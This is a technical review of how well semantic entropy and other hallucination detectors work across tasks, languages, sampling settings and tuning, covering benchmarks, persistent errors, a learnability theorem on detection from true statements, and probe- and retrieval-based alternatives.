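On new tasks and in new languages, wrong answers usually still have higher entropy than right ones, but the difference is sometimes so small that the score is barely better than chance. In a 2026 benchmark of four open models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.62 on question answering and 0.53 on summaries. The same entropy value can also correspond to different error rates in different settings.

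A low AUROC on a new task has two possible explanations. High entropy may no longer suggest missing knowledge, for example because the new questions have many good answers. Or the labels may be less accurate, because a marking rule that works for one-word answers in English can fail on summaries or in Urdu. Researchers can test which explanation is right by having people mark the same answers again and leaving the entropy scores unchanged. If the AUROC recovers, the labels were the problem.

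### Questions with several right answers

Suppose a model has to say in which year London hosted the Summer Olympics. London has hosted them three times, in 1908, 1948 and 2012. If four of ten sampled answers are 2012, three are 1948 and three are 1908, the semantic entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09 nats

All ten answers are true. The earlier set of six answers of Canberra, three of Sydney and one of Melbourne had a lower entropy, 0.90 nats, even though four were false. Any threshold that flags the question about Australia therefore also flags the one about London.

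Incomplete reference answers can hide this problem. If the dataset lists only 2012, the marking rule counts 1908 and 1948 as wrong, and the high entropy looks like a successful detection. The same flag is a false alarm when the dataset lists all three years.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found this upward shift in practice. Correct answers had higher uncertainty when a question had several right answers, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Underspecified questions, by contrast, had lower uncertainty than questions the models got wrong. The models often settled on one interpretation without acknowledging others. A model that always interprets the question as being about London's most recent Olympics would answer 2012 ten times, with an entropy of zero, even if the user meant the 1948 Games. Some models signalled this kind of ambiguity better when they stated their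 confidence in words.

Answers can also differ in precision without conflicting, like the year and the full date in the BSkyB example. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the pair "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". An even split between them scores 0.69 nats, the same as an even split between two contradictory answers.

### Long answers and open-ended writing

Longer answers can differ in content in more ways. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on SQuAD and the number of groups they fell into.

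If every sample forms its own group, discrete semantic entropy can't distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. With five samples, it is ln 5 (1.61 nats) for every question, and a constant score has an AUROC of 0.5. The version that uses token probabilities is often close to naive sequence entropy in this case, so the grouping adds little.

Open-ended writing is an extreme case. Five short stories about a lighthouse would all differ in meaning and get the maximum entropy score, but none would contain a false statement about the world. Programs raise a similar difficulty, since two of them can sort a list by different methods and return identical results. Running them on the same inputs would group them better than an entailment model trained on English sentences, but someone would have to supply the inputs.

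### OpenHalDet: eight kinds of task

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B in full, and ran selected experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. The sampling methods all used the same five answers per question, generated at temperature 1. GPT-4o mini labelled each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the researchers excluded the abstentions.

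The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four main models. SAPLMA, the classifier from earlier sections, was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Length-normalized entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
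| Maths | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science problems using theorems | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

(The published table has semantic entropy results on tool use only for the two Llama models.)

On question answering, semantic entropy ranked between 11th and 16th of the 17 methods listed, counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT separately. Length-normalized entropy ranked between 7th and 10th, and perplexity, which needs only one answer, between 4th and 6th.

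This is far below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues measured over their 30 combinations of model and dataset. They drew ten samples instead of five and asked the models to answer in one short sentence. The question-answering average in *OpenHalDet* also includes multiple-choice questions, questions about popular misconceptions, and questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer. The averages don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

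The maths results are easier to interpret. For the two Llama models, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.52, while length-normalized entropy had 0.76 and 0.73. Both methods used the same sampled answers and labels, so bad labels are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The grouping step in semantic entropy probably caused it, because step-by-step solutions rarely entail each other, even when they reach the same result.

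Faulty labels are a more likely explanation for the low scores on summaries. No detector reached 0.70 on any of the four models, not even the classifiers trained on labelled summaries. GPT-4o mini gave each summary a single label, however many claims it contained, and the summaries came from XSUM, where many reference summaries include details that the article doesn't support. GPT-4o mini also labelled the code, although unit tests could have checked it directly.

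There are two reasons to be cautious about the table. None of the AUROCs is below 0.50, even for detectors that seem to be guessing, so the researchers may have reversed scores that did worse than chance. Also, five of the 32 figures for length-normalized entropy are identical to perplexity's when given as percentages to two decimal places. Four of the five are for Qwen3 8B, and the matches look like a copying error.

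### HalluScan: a score that pointed the wrong way

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for a total of 600 responses across the four models. Asking the model to rate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688, followed by agreement between five sampled answers, with 0.638. Semantic entropy came fourth, with 0.527.

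That figure is for a reversed score. As normally defined, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.473, so it tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Cherif suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrase their answers in more varied ways when they are right. Someone using the method on a new task would need labelled answers to know whether to reverse the score.

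The published breakdown doesn't fit this explanation well. On TruthfulQA, the dataset built around misconceptions, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original score had 0.55, slightly better than chance. The clearest reversal was on ARC-Challenge, where the original score had an AUROC of 0.30, but that figure is based on only five wrong answers.

The score's meaning changes between tasks, so combining the datasets may have caused most of the reversal. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of the Natural Questions and 2.5% of the ARC questions, so about 87% of the pairs that the AUROC compares come from two different datasets. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects whether answers to ARC questions vary more than answers to the others, which has little to do with finding errors within a task.

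The labels may also have contributed. A program assigned them by matching responses to the stored answers, and the high error rate on TruthfulQA (93%) suggests that it marked some correct responses as wrong.

### Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some questions were about capitals, countries and official languages, and others were multiple-choice problems in science and the humanities. The models' accuracy fell steeply outside English, but the researchers conclude that the detectors' performance fell much less.

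For semantic entropy, they report how many times larger the change in accuracy was than the change in AUROC, on a logarithmic scale. Working backwards from those ratios gives the following changes on questions about capitals:

| Model | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Urdu | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 14% | 14 points |
| Llama 8B | 74% | 28% | 16 points |
| Mistral 24B | 80% | 29% | 14 points |
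| Llama 70B | 86% | 31% | 2 points |

(The ratios don't give the direction of the change in AUROC, but a fall is more likely.)

The ratio makes the detectors look more robust than they are. Accuracy can fall almost to zero, but a useful detector's AUROC only has to fall to 0.5 to be no better than guessing. If semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 in English, a fall of 14 points would remove nearly half of its advantage over guessing. A detector that was at chance in both languages would also get an excellent ratio. Still, semantic entropy lost little for the largest model, even though most of its Urdu answers were wrong.

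The raw entropies changed much more. On questions about capitals, Mistral 24B's average token entropy was 0.325 in English and 1.762 in Urdu. The researchers attribute this to tokenization, since tokenizers split text in low-resource languages into more tokens, and the model has seen those tokens less often in training. But the model was also wrong far more often in Urdu, so some of the extra entropy correctly indicates errors. A threshold of 1.0, well above the English average, would probably flag most answers in Urdu, including many right ones.

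Both explanations for poor transfer apply here. The researchers marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, and checked this rule by hand on 50 responses per language for each of the three kinds of factual question. The rule was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. Proper names are hard for this rule to match because a foreign place name can have several spellings in Urdu or Bengali script.

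The formula for independent label errors gives a rough estimate of this effect. If 5% of the labels of each kind were wrong in English and 12% in Urdu, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 in both languages would have a measured AUROC of 0.77 in English and 0.73 in Urdu. Faulty labels could therefore account for a drop of about four points, but probably not one of 14 points.

The researchers also had to change how they grouped the answers. They used LaBSE, which represents sentences from many languages as vectors, and grouped answers whose similarity was above 0.75, a cut-off they chose with the help of native speakers. So even a score that doesn't use correctness labels can require people to judge meaning in each new language.

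### Arabic and English

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) compared detectors in English and Arabic on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and kept 772 questions in both languages. Their detectors are classifiers trained on hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 91.1% of a sample of 180.

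Token probabilities were about equally informative in English and Arabic. Classifiers trained and tested on these features alone had an average AUROC of 0.64 in both languages, but individual models differed. For Ministral 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.70 in English to 0.59 in Arabic, while for Silma 9B, an Arabic-focused model, it rose from 0.64 to 0.72.

Alansari and colleagues report that token probabilities are systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic, which they attribute to its complex word formation. Arabic attaches words such as "and", "the" and "his" to neighbouring words, so one noun can appear in many forms. Before applying a classifier across languages, the team rescaled each feature separately in each language so that the distributions matched. This requires a set of answers in the new language, but the answers don't need labels.

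Rescaling didn't always make a detector work across languages. With all the features combined, Phi-4-mini's detector had an AUROC of 0.78 in Arabic whether it was trained in English or in Arabic. Silma's detector had an AUROC of 0.43 or 0.44, worse than chance, when it was trained in one language and tested in the other.

Alansari and colleagues also examined entropy on its own. On the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, the scores for hallucinated and correct answers overlapped heavily for most models. They suggest that uncertainty in Arabic may partly reflect word formation and the many ways to say the same thing, rather than missing knowledge. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and entropy separated hallucinated from correct answers more clearly for three of the six models on HalluScore, a set of questions written in Arabic. Both sets are in Arabic, so the questions must have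 mattered as well.

Their measure also differs from the usual token entropy because it uses only the probability p of the most likely token at each step. It sums −p ln p over the answer and divides by the logarithm of the answer's length. It ignores how the rest of the probability is spread, which is where the many forms of an Arabic word would show up.

### Sampling settings and vocabulary

Entropy can also change without any change in language or task. *OpenHalDet* sampled at temperature 1 and kept the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. *HalluScan* used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 0.95. Here is what each setting does to a distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

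| Setting | Resulting distribution | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| *HalluScan* | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.76 |
| *OpenHalDet* | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.64 |

The *OpenHalDet* settings give a lower entropy despite the higher temperature because they remove the third token. So reporting the temperature alone is not enough to make two scores comparable.

Models also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the average token entropy even when the uncertainty is the same. Suppose a model is uncertain about a surname, with an entropy of 1.2 nats, but certain about how to spell it. The average token entropy is 1.2 if the surname is one token, but 0.4 if it is three tokens and all the uncertainty is in the first. Adding up the entropies instead would give 1.2 in both cases. A larger vocabulary also raises the maximum possible entropy, from 10.4 nats for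 32,000 tokens to 11.8 for 128,000, though real distributions rarely come close to it.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared Pythia 7B with Dolly v2 7B, which has the same pretrained weights but was then tuned to follow instructions. On questions about cause and effect, average entropy was 1.32 nats for Pythia and 0.92 for Dolly, while random guessing would give 1.39. Dolly was also overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.36, compared with 0.13 for Pythia.

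Lower entropy after tuning seems to be common. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that instruction tuning reduced two measures of uncertainty, one for single tokens and one for whole outputs, in nearly all the models and tasks it tested. The size of the reduction varied, and a third measure fell on maths, code and sentence completion but showed a different pattern in open-ended writing. No single correction factor would therefore convert a base model's scores into a tuned model's.

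Tuning can also raise semantic entropy. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), tuning lengthened the written explanations for answers in every model and on every benchmark. Longer text tends to fall into more groups of meaning, so a model's per-token entropy can fall while its samples still seem to disagree.

Tuning may not make a model's entropy less accurate in general. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures calibration differently, by comparing the entropy of the text a model writes with how well the model predicts real text. On this measure, instruction tuning generally reduced the error. Llama 3 was an exception, but the researchers doubt that result. Others have also had problems with the Llama 3 models, and they suspect that the tokenizer configuration may be the cause.

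Reasoning models go through a further stage of training in which a program checks their answers, for example to maths problems, and the training makes successful answers more likely. Reference answers can therefore change the entropy itself, as well as how a detector is tested. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy can fall to very low levels during this training, and that larger falls are associated with worse calibration. Entropy falls mainly because training makes tokens from better-than-average answers more probable, which takes probability away from the alternatives.

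Further training can change a model's entropy scores, and how much this harms a detector depends on whether the scores keep their order. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4 as the capital of Australia, and further training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats, but the model still prefers the wrong answer. Training that rewards answers people prefer could have the same effect if it favours confident answers. If scores fall in a similar way on every question, wrong answers still score higher than right ones, and the detector only needs a new threshold. A new threshold doesn't help if the model almost always repeats its answer when asked the same question again, whatever the question, because right and wrong answers then have nearly the same entropy.

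### Commercial models and token probabilities

*OpenHalDet*, *HalluScan*, *CrossHallu* and the low-resource study all tested open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so their results don't directly measure how entropy behaves in the leading commercial models of 2026. Earlier experiments included some commercial models. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 for their biographies, and Villani and colleagues calculated token entropies for four OpenAI models, so OpenAI must have supplied at least some token probabilities for them.

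A list of the top few probabilities gives only a range for the entropy. Suppose a provider reveals that the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If the remaining 0.1 belongs to one token, the entropy is 0.90 nats. If it is spread evenly over the rest of a 32,000-token vocabulary, the entropy is 1.94 nats. Perplexity is easier to calculate, because it needs only the probability of each token the model wrote.

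When a provider reveals no probabilities, users can still calculate discrete semantic entropy or run SelfCheckGPT if they can sample several answers at a known temperature. Doing without probabilities may not hurt detection much. On question answering in *OpenHalDet*, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, which uses only the text of the answers, beat semantic entropy with token probabilities on all four models. Pesaranghader and Li describe using a separate open model as a substitute, but the score would then also depend on that model's vocabulary and tuning.

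## Can entropy catch an error that the model makes every time?

Entropy cannot catch an error that the model makes in every sample, because the entropy is then zero, just as it is for a right answer that the model gives every time. Rephrasing the question exposes some of these errors, but others persist through every rephrasing that researchers have tried. Detecting those requires other information, such as labelled examples, a source text or possibly the model's internal states.

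### Why the score is the same for Sydney and Canberra

If a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and answers Sydney every time, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten answers were Canberra, the correct one. Because entropy can't be lower than zero, a threshold low enough to flag Sydney would flag every answer to every question.

More samples help only if the model gives Canberra some probability. If that probability is 5%, there is only a 0.6% chance that 100 samples all miss Canberra. If it is zero, even a million samples will all be Sydney.

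Raising the temperature doesn't help either. If a model puts 0.98 on Sydney and 0.02 on Canberra, sampling at a temperature of 2 raises the entropy from 0.10 to 0.38 nats. But the entropy rises by the same amount if the model puts 0.98 on Canberra and 0.02 on Sydney.

The same argument applies to any score computed only from the model's output distribution. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, the answer "Sydney" would go from wrong to right, but the model's probabilities, and therefore the score, would stay the same.

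Entropy can still be useful, because low-entropy answers can be right more often on average than high-entropy ones, but persistent errors limit how well it can work. Suppose 30% of wrong answers have zero entropy and the other 70% have higher entropy than every right answer. If half of the right answers also have zero entropy, each persistent error ties with that half and ranks below the rest. With a tie counted as half a success, the AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.775, even though entropy ranks the other errors perfectly.

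Farquhar and colleagues accept that semantic entropy does not address models that are consistently wrong because of false training data or systematic failures of reasoning, and they say these problems need separate treatment. They argue that arbitrary errors make up a large share of the total, but their evidence is indirect because it rests on the weaker results of a trained detector.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

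Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it is able to give the right answer. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question six times, once with the most probable tokens and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the reference, the researchers count the fact as known.
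2. They ask the same question with different text around it, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. A wrong answer is now an error despite knowledge.
3. They measure the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy.
4. They count an error as certain if it passes a threshold, which they set to separate right answers from wrong ones with as few mistakes as possible.

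In one example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Across models, datasets and types of prompt, the base models got 4% to 14% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong in this way.

Between 9% and 43% of these errors were certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These are the percentages for the instruction-tuned models:

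| Model | TriviaQA, token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27.4 | 14.9 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| Mistral | 22.4 | 22.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Gemma | 24.8 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 24.0 |

A flag set at that threshold would miss these shares of errors. Semantic entropy usually missed fewer errors than token probability did. The researchers used the 2023 formula for semantic entropy, and the 2024 version might do better.

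The percentages exclude errors on questions that the model never answered correctly. Those questions made up about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions for the base models, and the table doesn't show how certain the models were of those wrong answers.

These errors are also consistent only under one prompt, since a different prompt produced the right answer six times out of six. Semantic entropy is normally computed from samples of a single prompt, so it can miss them. Pooling samples from several prompts might expose them. If the pooled answers were split evenly between polar bear and Arctic fox, the entropy would be 0.69 nats.

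Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the confident errors were noise. They compared the sets of confident errors from pairs of prompt types, using semantic entropy on Natural Questions. The sets overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. So some questions tend to produce confident errors, although most of the errors changed with the prompt.

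Instruction tuning made the models more confident in their errors. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 before tuning, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 afterwards. Gemma 2 27B was about as confident in its errors as the smaller 9B version.

### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. Claude, another language model, split each answer into claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or unsupported.

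To score a claim, the program took 25 sampled answers to the same prompt. An entailment model decided whether each of them supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy of those three shares. The table compares unsupported claims that began a run with unsupported claims that came directly after another one:

| Model size | First in a run (nats) | Later in a run (nats) | Difference |
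|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the score was lower where most of the errors were.

Token entropy followed a similar pattern. For the 8B model, it averaged 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim, 1.39 at the start of the claim and 0.63 afterwards. Van der Poel and colleagues found the same rise and fall in summaries that people had written, and Chakrabarti's figures show it in text that the models wrote themselves.

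The semantic entropy test compares unsupported claims only with each other. Without scores for supported claims, it gives no AUROC and no miss rate.

A low score also doesn't mean the model would repeat the claim. If 24 of the 25 sampled answers don't mention a claim and one contradicts it, the score is 0.17 nats, the same as the average for the 8B model's later claims. A detail the model invented once can therefore score as low as a falsehood it repeats every time. Later claims may contain more of these one-off details, which would explain at least part of the drop.

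### Sorting errors by rephrasing the question

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested directly for errors that persist after rephrasing. They define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer and don't count admissions of uncertainty, whereas Janiak and colleagues counted every refusal as one. Only 35% of 91 earlier papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error, but 23 of the 24 first authors Kim and colleagues surveyed agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be treated separately.

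They put questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. If a model got a question wrong, they asked it again using 30 paraphrases, three instructions to give only the answer, and five sampling settings, which makes 450 combinations. They then gave the error one of three labels:

- Recoverable: at least one combination produced the right answer.
- Admitted uncertainty: no combination produced the right answer, but the model said at least once that it didn't know or wasn't sure.
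- Persistent: every response was wrong, and none admitted uncertainty.

They also labelled the errors again after adding a fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. This changed the shares dramatically:

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |

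Most errors that had looked persistent were on questions where the model would admit uncertainty if invited to.

(These shares are for ten paraphrases. Labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8.)

One right answer among hundreds of wrong ones makes an error recoverable rather than persistent, and one "I don't know" can also take it out of the persistent group. For the median recoverable error, only 13% of the variants produced the right answer with Llama and 17% with Gemma, so many recoverable errors could still give the same wrong answer in all ten samples of the original question. Testing more paraphrases can only turn persistent errors into recoverable ones, so Kim and colleagues treat the persistent share as an upper limit.

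This labelling depends on reference answers. If a model says Sydney in all 450 combinations, its responses are as consistent as they would be on a question it always gets right. The rephrasing test can therefore sort known errors into types but can't reveal a persistent error on a new question.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues call persistent errors confabulations and recoverable ones semantic illusions. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, a wrong answer that is arbitrary and changes from sample to sample. Kim and colleagues take the word from medicine, where it describes false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in their memory.

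The two definitions overlap, because a persistent error in the sense of Kim and colleagues doesn't have to be the same wrong answer each time. It only requires that the right answer never appears. The table applies both definitions to possible answers about Australia's capital:

| Ten answers to the original question | Answers to rephrased questions | Semantic entropy (nats) | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
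|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Sydney | All Sydney | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| 5 Sydney, 3 Melbourne, 2 Perth | Never Canberra | 1.03 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 6 Sydney, 4 Canberra | Sometimes Canberra | 0.67 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| All Sydney | Sometimes Canberra | 0 | Unclear | Semantic illusion |

The table covers cases where the model gives a wrong main answer and never expresses uncertainty. The last row is unclear because the error is stable across samples but depends on wording that shouldn't matter.

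Entropy can detect errors like those in the second row. Random guesses at an unknown birthday are a realistic example. So the 36% of errors that were persistent under the answer-only instructions do not all have zero entropy.

### How well existing detectors found persistent errors

Kim and colleagues used these labels to evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Semantic entropy was not one of them. The closest were SelfCheckGPT and a method that looks for contradictions between a model's own statements. These two and five others use some form of uncertainty, in some cases read from the model's internal states. The table shows averages over the seven:

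| | Persistent | Recoverable | Admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, answer only | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, answer only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond mostly to uncertainty that a model would express, which the researchers don't consider hallucination, and that the detectors tend to miss persistent errors. This weakness appears only when the model is allowed to answer "I don't know". With the answer-only instructions, persistent errors scored higher than recoverable ones, and the detectors missed slightly fewer of them.

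The detectors received only the original question in both conditions, so the scores changed because the labels did. About 30 of the 36 percentage points of persistent errors moved to admitted uncertainty. Averaging the new scores in those proportions gives (4 × 0.42 + 30 × 0.57) / 34, or 0.55, almost the same as the old score of 0.54.

Kim and colleagues count a high score for admitted uncertainty as a detector error. But under their labels, a model may have confidently answered Sydney to the original question and said "I don't know" only when a different instruction allowed it. Flagging the original answer is then useful, because that answer is wrong. The results therefore fit the argument about identical distributions. The detectors did better where the model had some uncertainty to measure, and worse on wrong answers that it gave even when it could have declined to answer.

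The seven detectors vary widely around these averages. The miss rate of 50.4% has a standard deviation of 33.5 points, and the scores have standard deviations between 0.19 and 0.29. Some of the groups are small. Among 1,000 wrong answers, about 40 would be persistent when "I don't know" was allowed, and about 20 would show admitted uncertainty with the answer-only instructions. The difference between 0.61 and 0.54 is therefore weak evidence, and the 50.4% figure is rough.

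### A theorem about learning from true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn to find hallucinations from true statements alone. Their mathematical setting has four parts:

- A list of all possible statements, which can be infinite.
- A list of possible worlds. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it, and one of them is the real world. The detector doesn't know which.
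- A language model, represented by the set of statements it can produce. It hallucinates if any of them is false in the real world.
- A detector, which receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, until each has appeared at least once. It can check whether the model produces a given statement and whether that statement is true in a given world. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates.

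The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late that is. It can use unlimited computing power.

The setting comes from language identification, a problem E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. A learner sees sentences from an unknown language and has to work out which language it is. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is possible exactly when the learner can identify the real world in the same way.

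If a learner can identify the real world, a detector can go through the list of statements and check whether the model produces any that are false in that world. If the model does produce a false statement, the detector will reach it after a finite number of steps.

For the other direction, suppose that a detector exists. The learner can rule out any world in which a statement it has received is false. Over time this eliminates every wrong world except those that contain all the true statements plus some false ones, since no true statement contradicts them. To eliminate these, the learner gives each remaining world to the detector as if it were a language model. The detector eventually flags the worlds with added false statements as hallucinating, and the learner picks the first world on the list that is consistent with the statements received so far and is not flagged.

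Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections of languages can be identified from valid examples alone, and few can. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detecting hallucinations from true statements alone is typically impossible.

### Why false examples make a difference

The problem appears in a small example where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world they are all true. In each of the others, only the first n are true, for some number n. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where they are all true.

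The detector now sees statement 1 over and over. If only statement 1 is true, it must eventually report a hallucination. When it does, the sequence alternates statements 1 and 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then adds statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so this sequence could also have come from the world where all of them are true. In that world, the detector never settles on the right answer, because it reports a hallucination infinitely many times.

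(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. They state that no detector exists for it. This seems to be a mistake, because the smallest number in the sequence eventually identifies the world. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the task becomes easy. It checks each one and reports a hallucination as soon as it finds one that the model can produce. If the model can produce the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", that statement will eventually appear, labelled as false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable list of possible worlds.

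### How much the theorem means in practice

Karbasi and colleagues say their results show that expert-labelled examples are essential for training detectors. But the strategy in their proof is a lookup that finds a false statement only after someone has labelled that exact statement, and it relies on every statement eventually getting a label. The proof doesn't establish how many labels a detector needs before it can recognize false statements it hasn't seen. The researchers list the number of labels and the effect of labelling errors as open questions.

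The theorem also concerns whether a model can ever produce a false statement, while users want to know whether a particular answer is false. All current language models produce some false statements, so a program that always answered "yes, it hallucinates" would be right about every one of these models.

The theorem treats a language model as a set of statements without probabilities, so entropy doesn't appear in it. The result therefore doesn't rule out using entropy to find arbitrary errors without labels. The theorem also requires a detector to succeed in every possible world and for every order of examples. A detector that ranks most answers correctly can be useful without meeting that standard.

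True statements can be enough to identify the real world when facts exclude each other. If Australia has exactly one capital in every possible world, the statement that it is Canberra also rules out Sydney. When every statement answers a question with exactly one right answer, no world can contain all the truths of another plus something extra, so the elimination step is enough. Stored reference answers work the same way, because each correct answer also shows which other answers are wrong. This doesn't work for something like a list of a scientist's publications, where one real title doesn't show that another is invented.

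### Looking inside the model

A model can have different internal states for two questions even when its output distributions are identical. A probe trained on those states could therefore distinguish the wrong answer "Sydney" from a right answer with the same entropy, if the error leaves some trace in them.

Training a probe apparently helps to catch confident errors on facts the model knows. Simhi and colleagues compared methods for deciding when a model should not answer. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general but much less well on confident errors, while a linear probe did only slightly worse on the confident ones. Raising the share of confident errors in the probe's training data to 65% improved its results on them.

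The trace may be weaker when the model lacks the fact. In another experiment, Simhi and colleagues shifted the base models' internal states in the direction typical of right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed in all six attempts.

Kim and colleagues report more encouraging results. Of the uncertainty methods they tested, those based on internal states were the best at detecting persistent errors, and they detected more persistent errors than recoverable ones. However, there were only four such methods. The accuracy probes of Kossen and colleagues showed little sign of finding errors that entropy misses.

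Training a probe also takes labelled examples of persistent errors. If these are 4% of wrong answers, labelling 1,000 wrong answers yields about 40, and each has to go through the rephrasing test. Internal states also can't reveal a change in the world after training. If Australia moved its capital after training ended, the model's internal states and output distribution would stay the same.

### Retrieval and checking against sources

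An outside source can contradict an answer even when its entropy is zero. A search for Australia's capital returns Canberra, even if the model answers Sydney every time.

In tests by Kim and colleagues, only methods that added external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the persistent errors they detected, about 20%. Uncertainty-based methods corrected 2% to 4% of persistent errors, compared with about 30% of recoverable ones. A 20% share is still low for methods meant to supply missing facts, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it depends on whether the added text contains the fact the model lacks. They recommend trying different phrasings before adding external knowledge, since rephrasing often takes fewer resources and can correct recoverable errors.

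A stronger language model can also serve as the outside source. Chakrabarti compared the probabilities that a small Qwen3 model and Qwen3 14B gave each token. If the small model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 and the larger one gives it 0.02, the log-probabilities differ by 3.9 nats, while the small model's entropy is only about 0.1 nats. A statistical model fitted to these differences, without correctness labels, separated unsupported tokens from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71.

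This approach fails if both models make the same mistake, because the difference is then close to zero. Simhi and colleagues found an overlap of only 9% to 16% between different models' errors on questions that both could answer, so a second model might catch many of these errors, but models probably share popular misconceptions more often.

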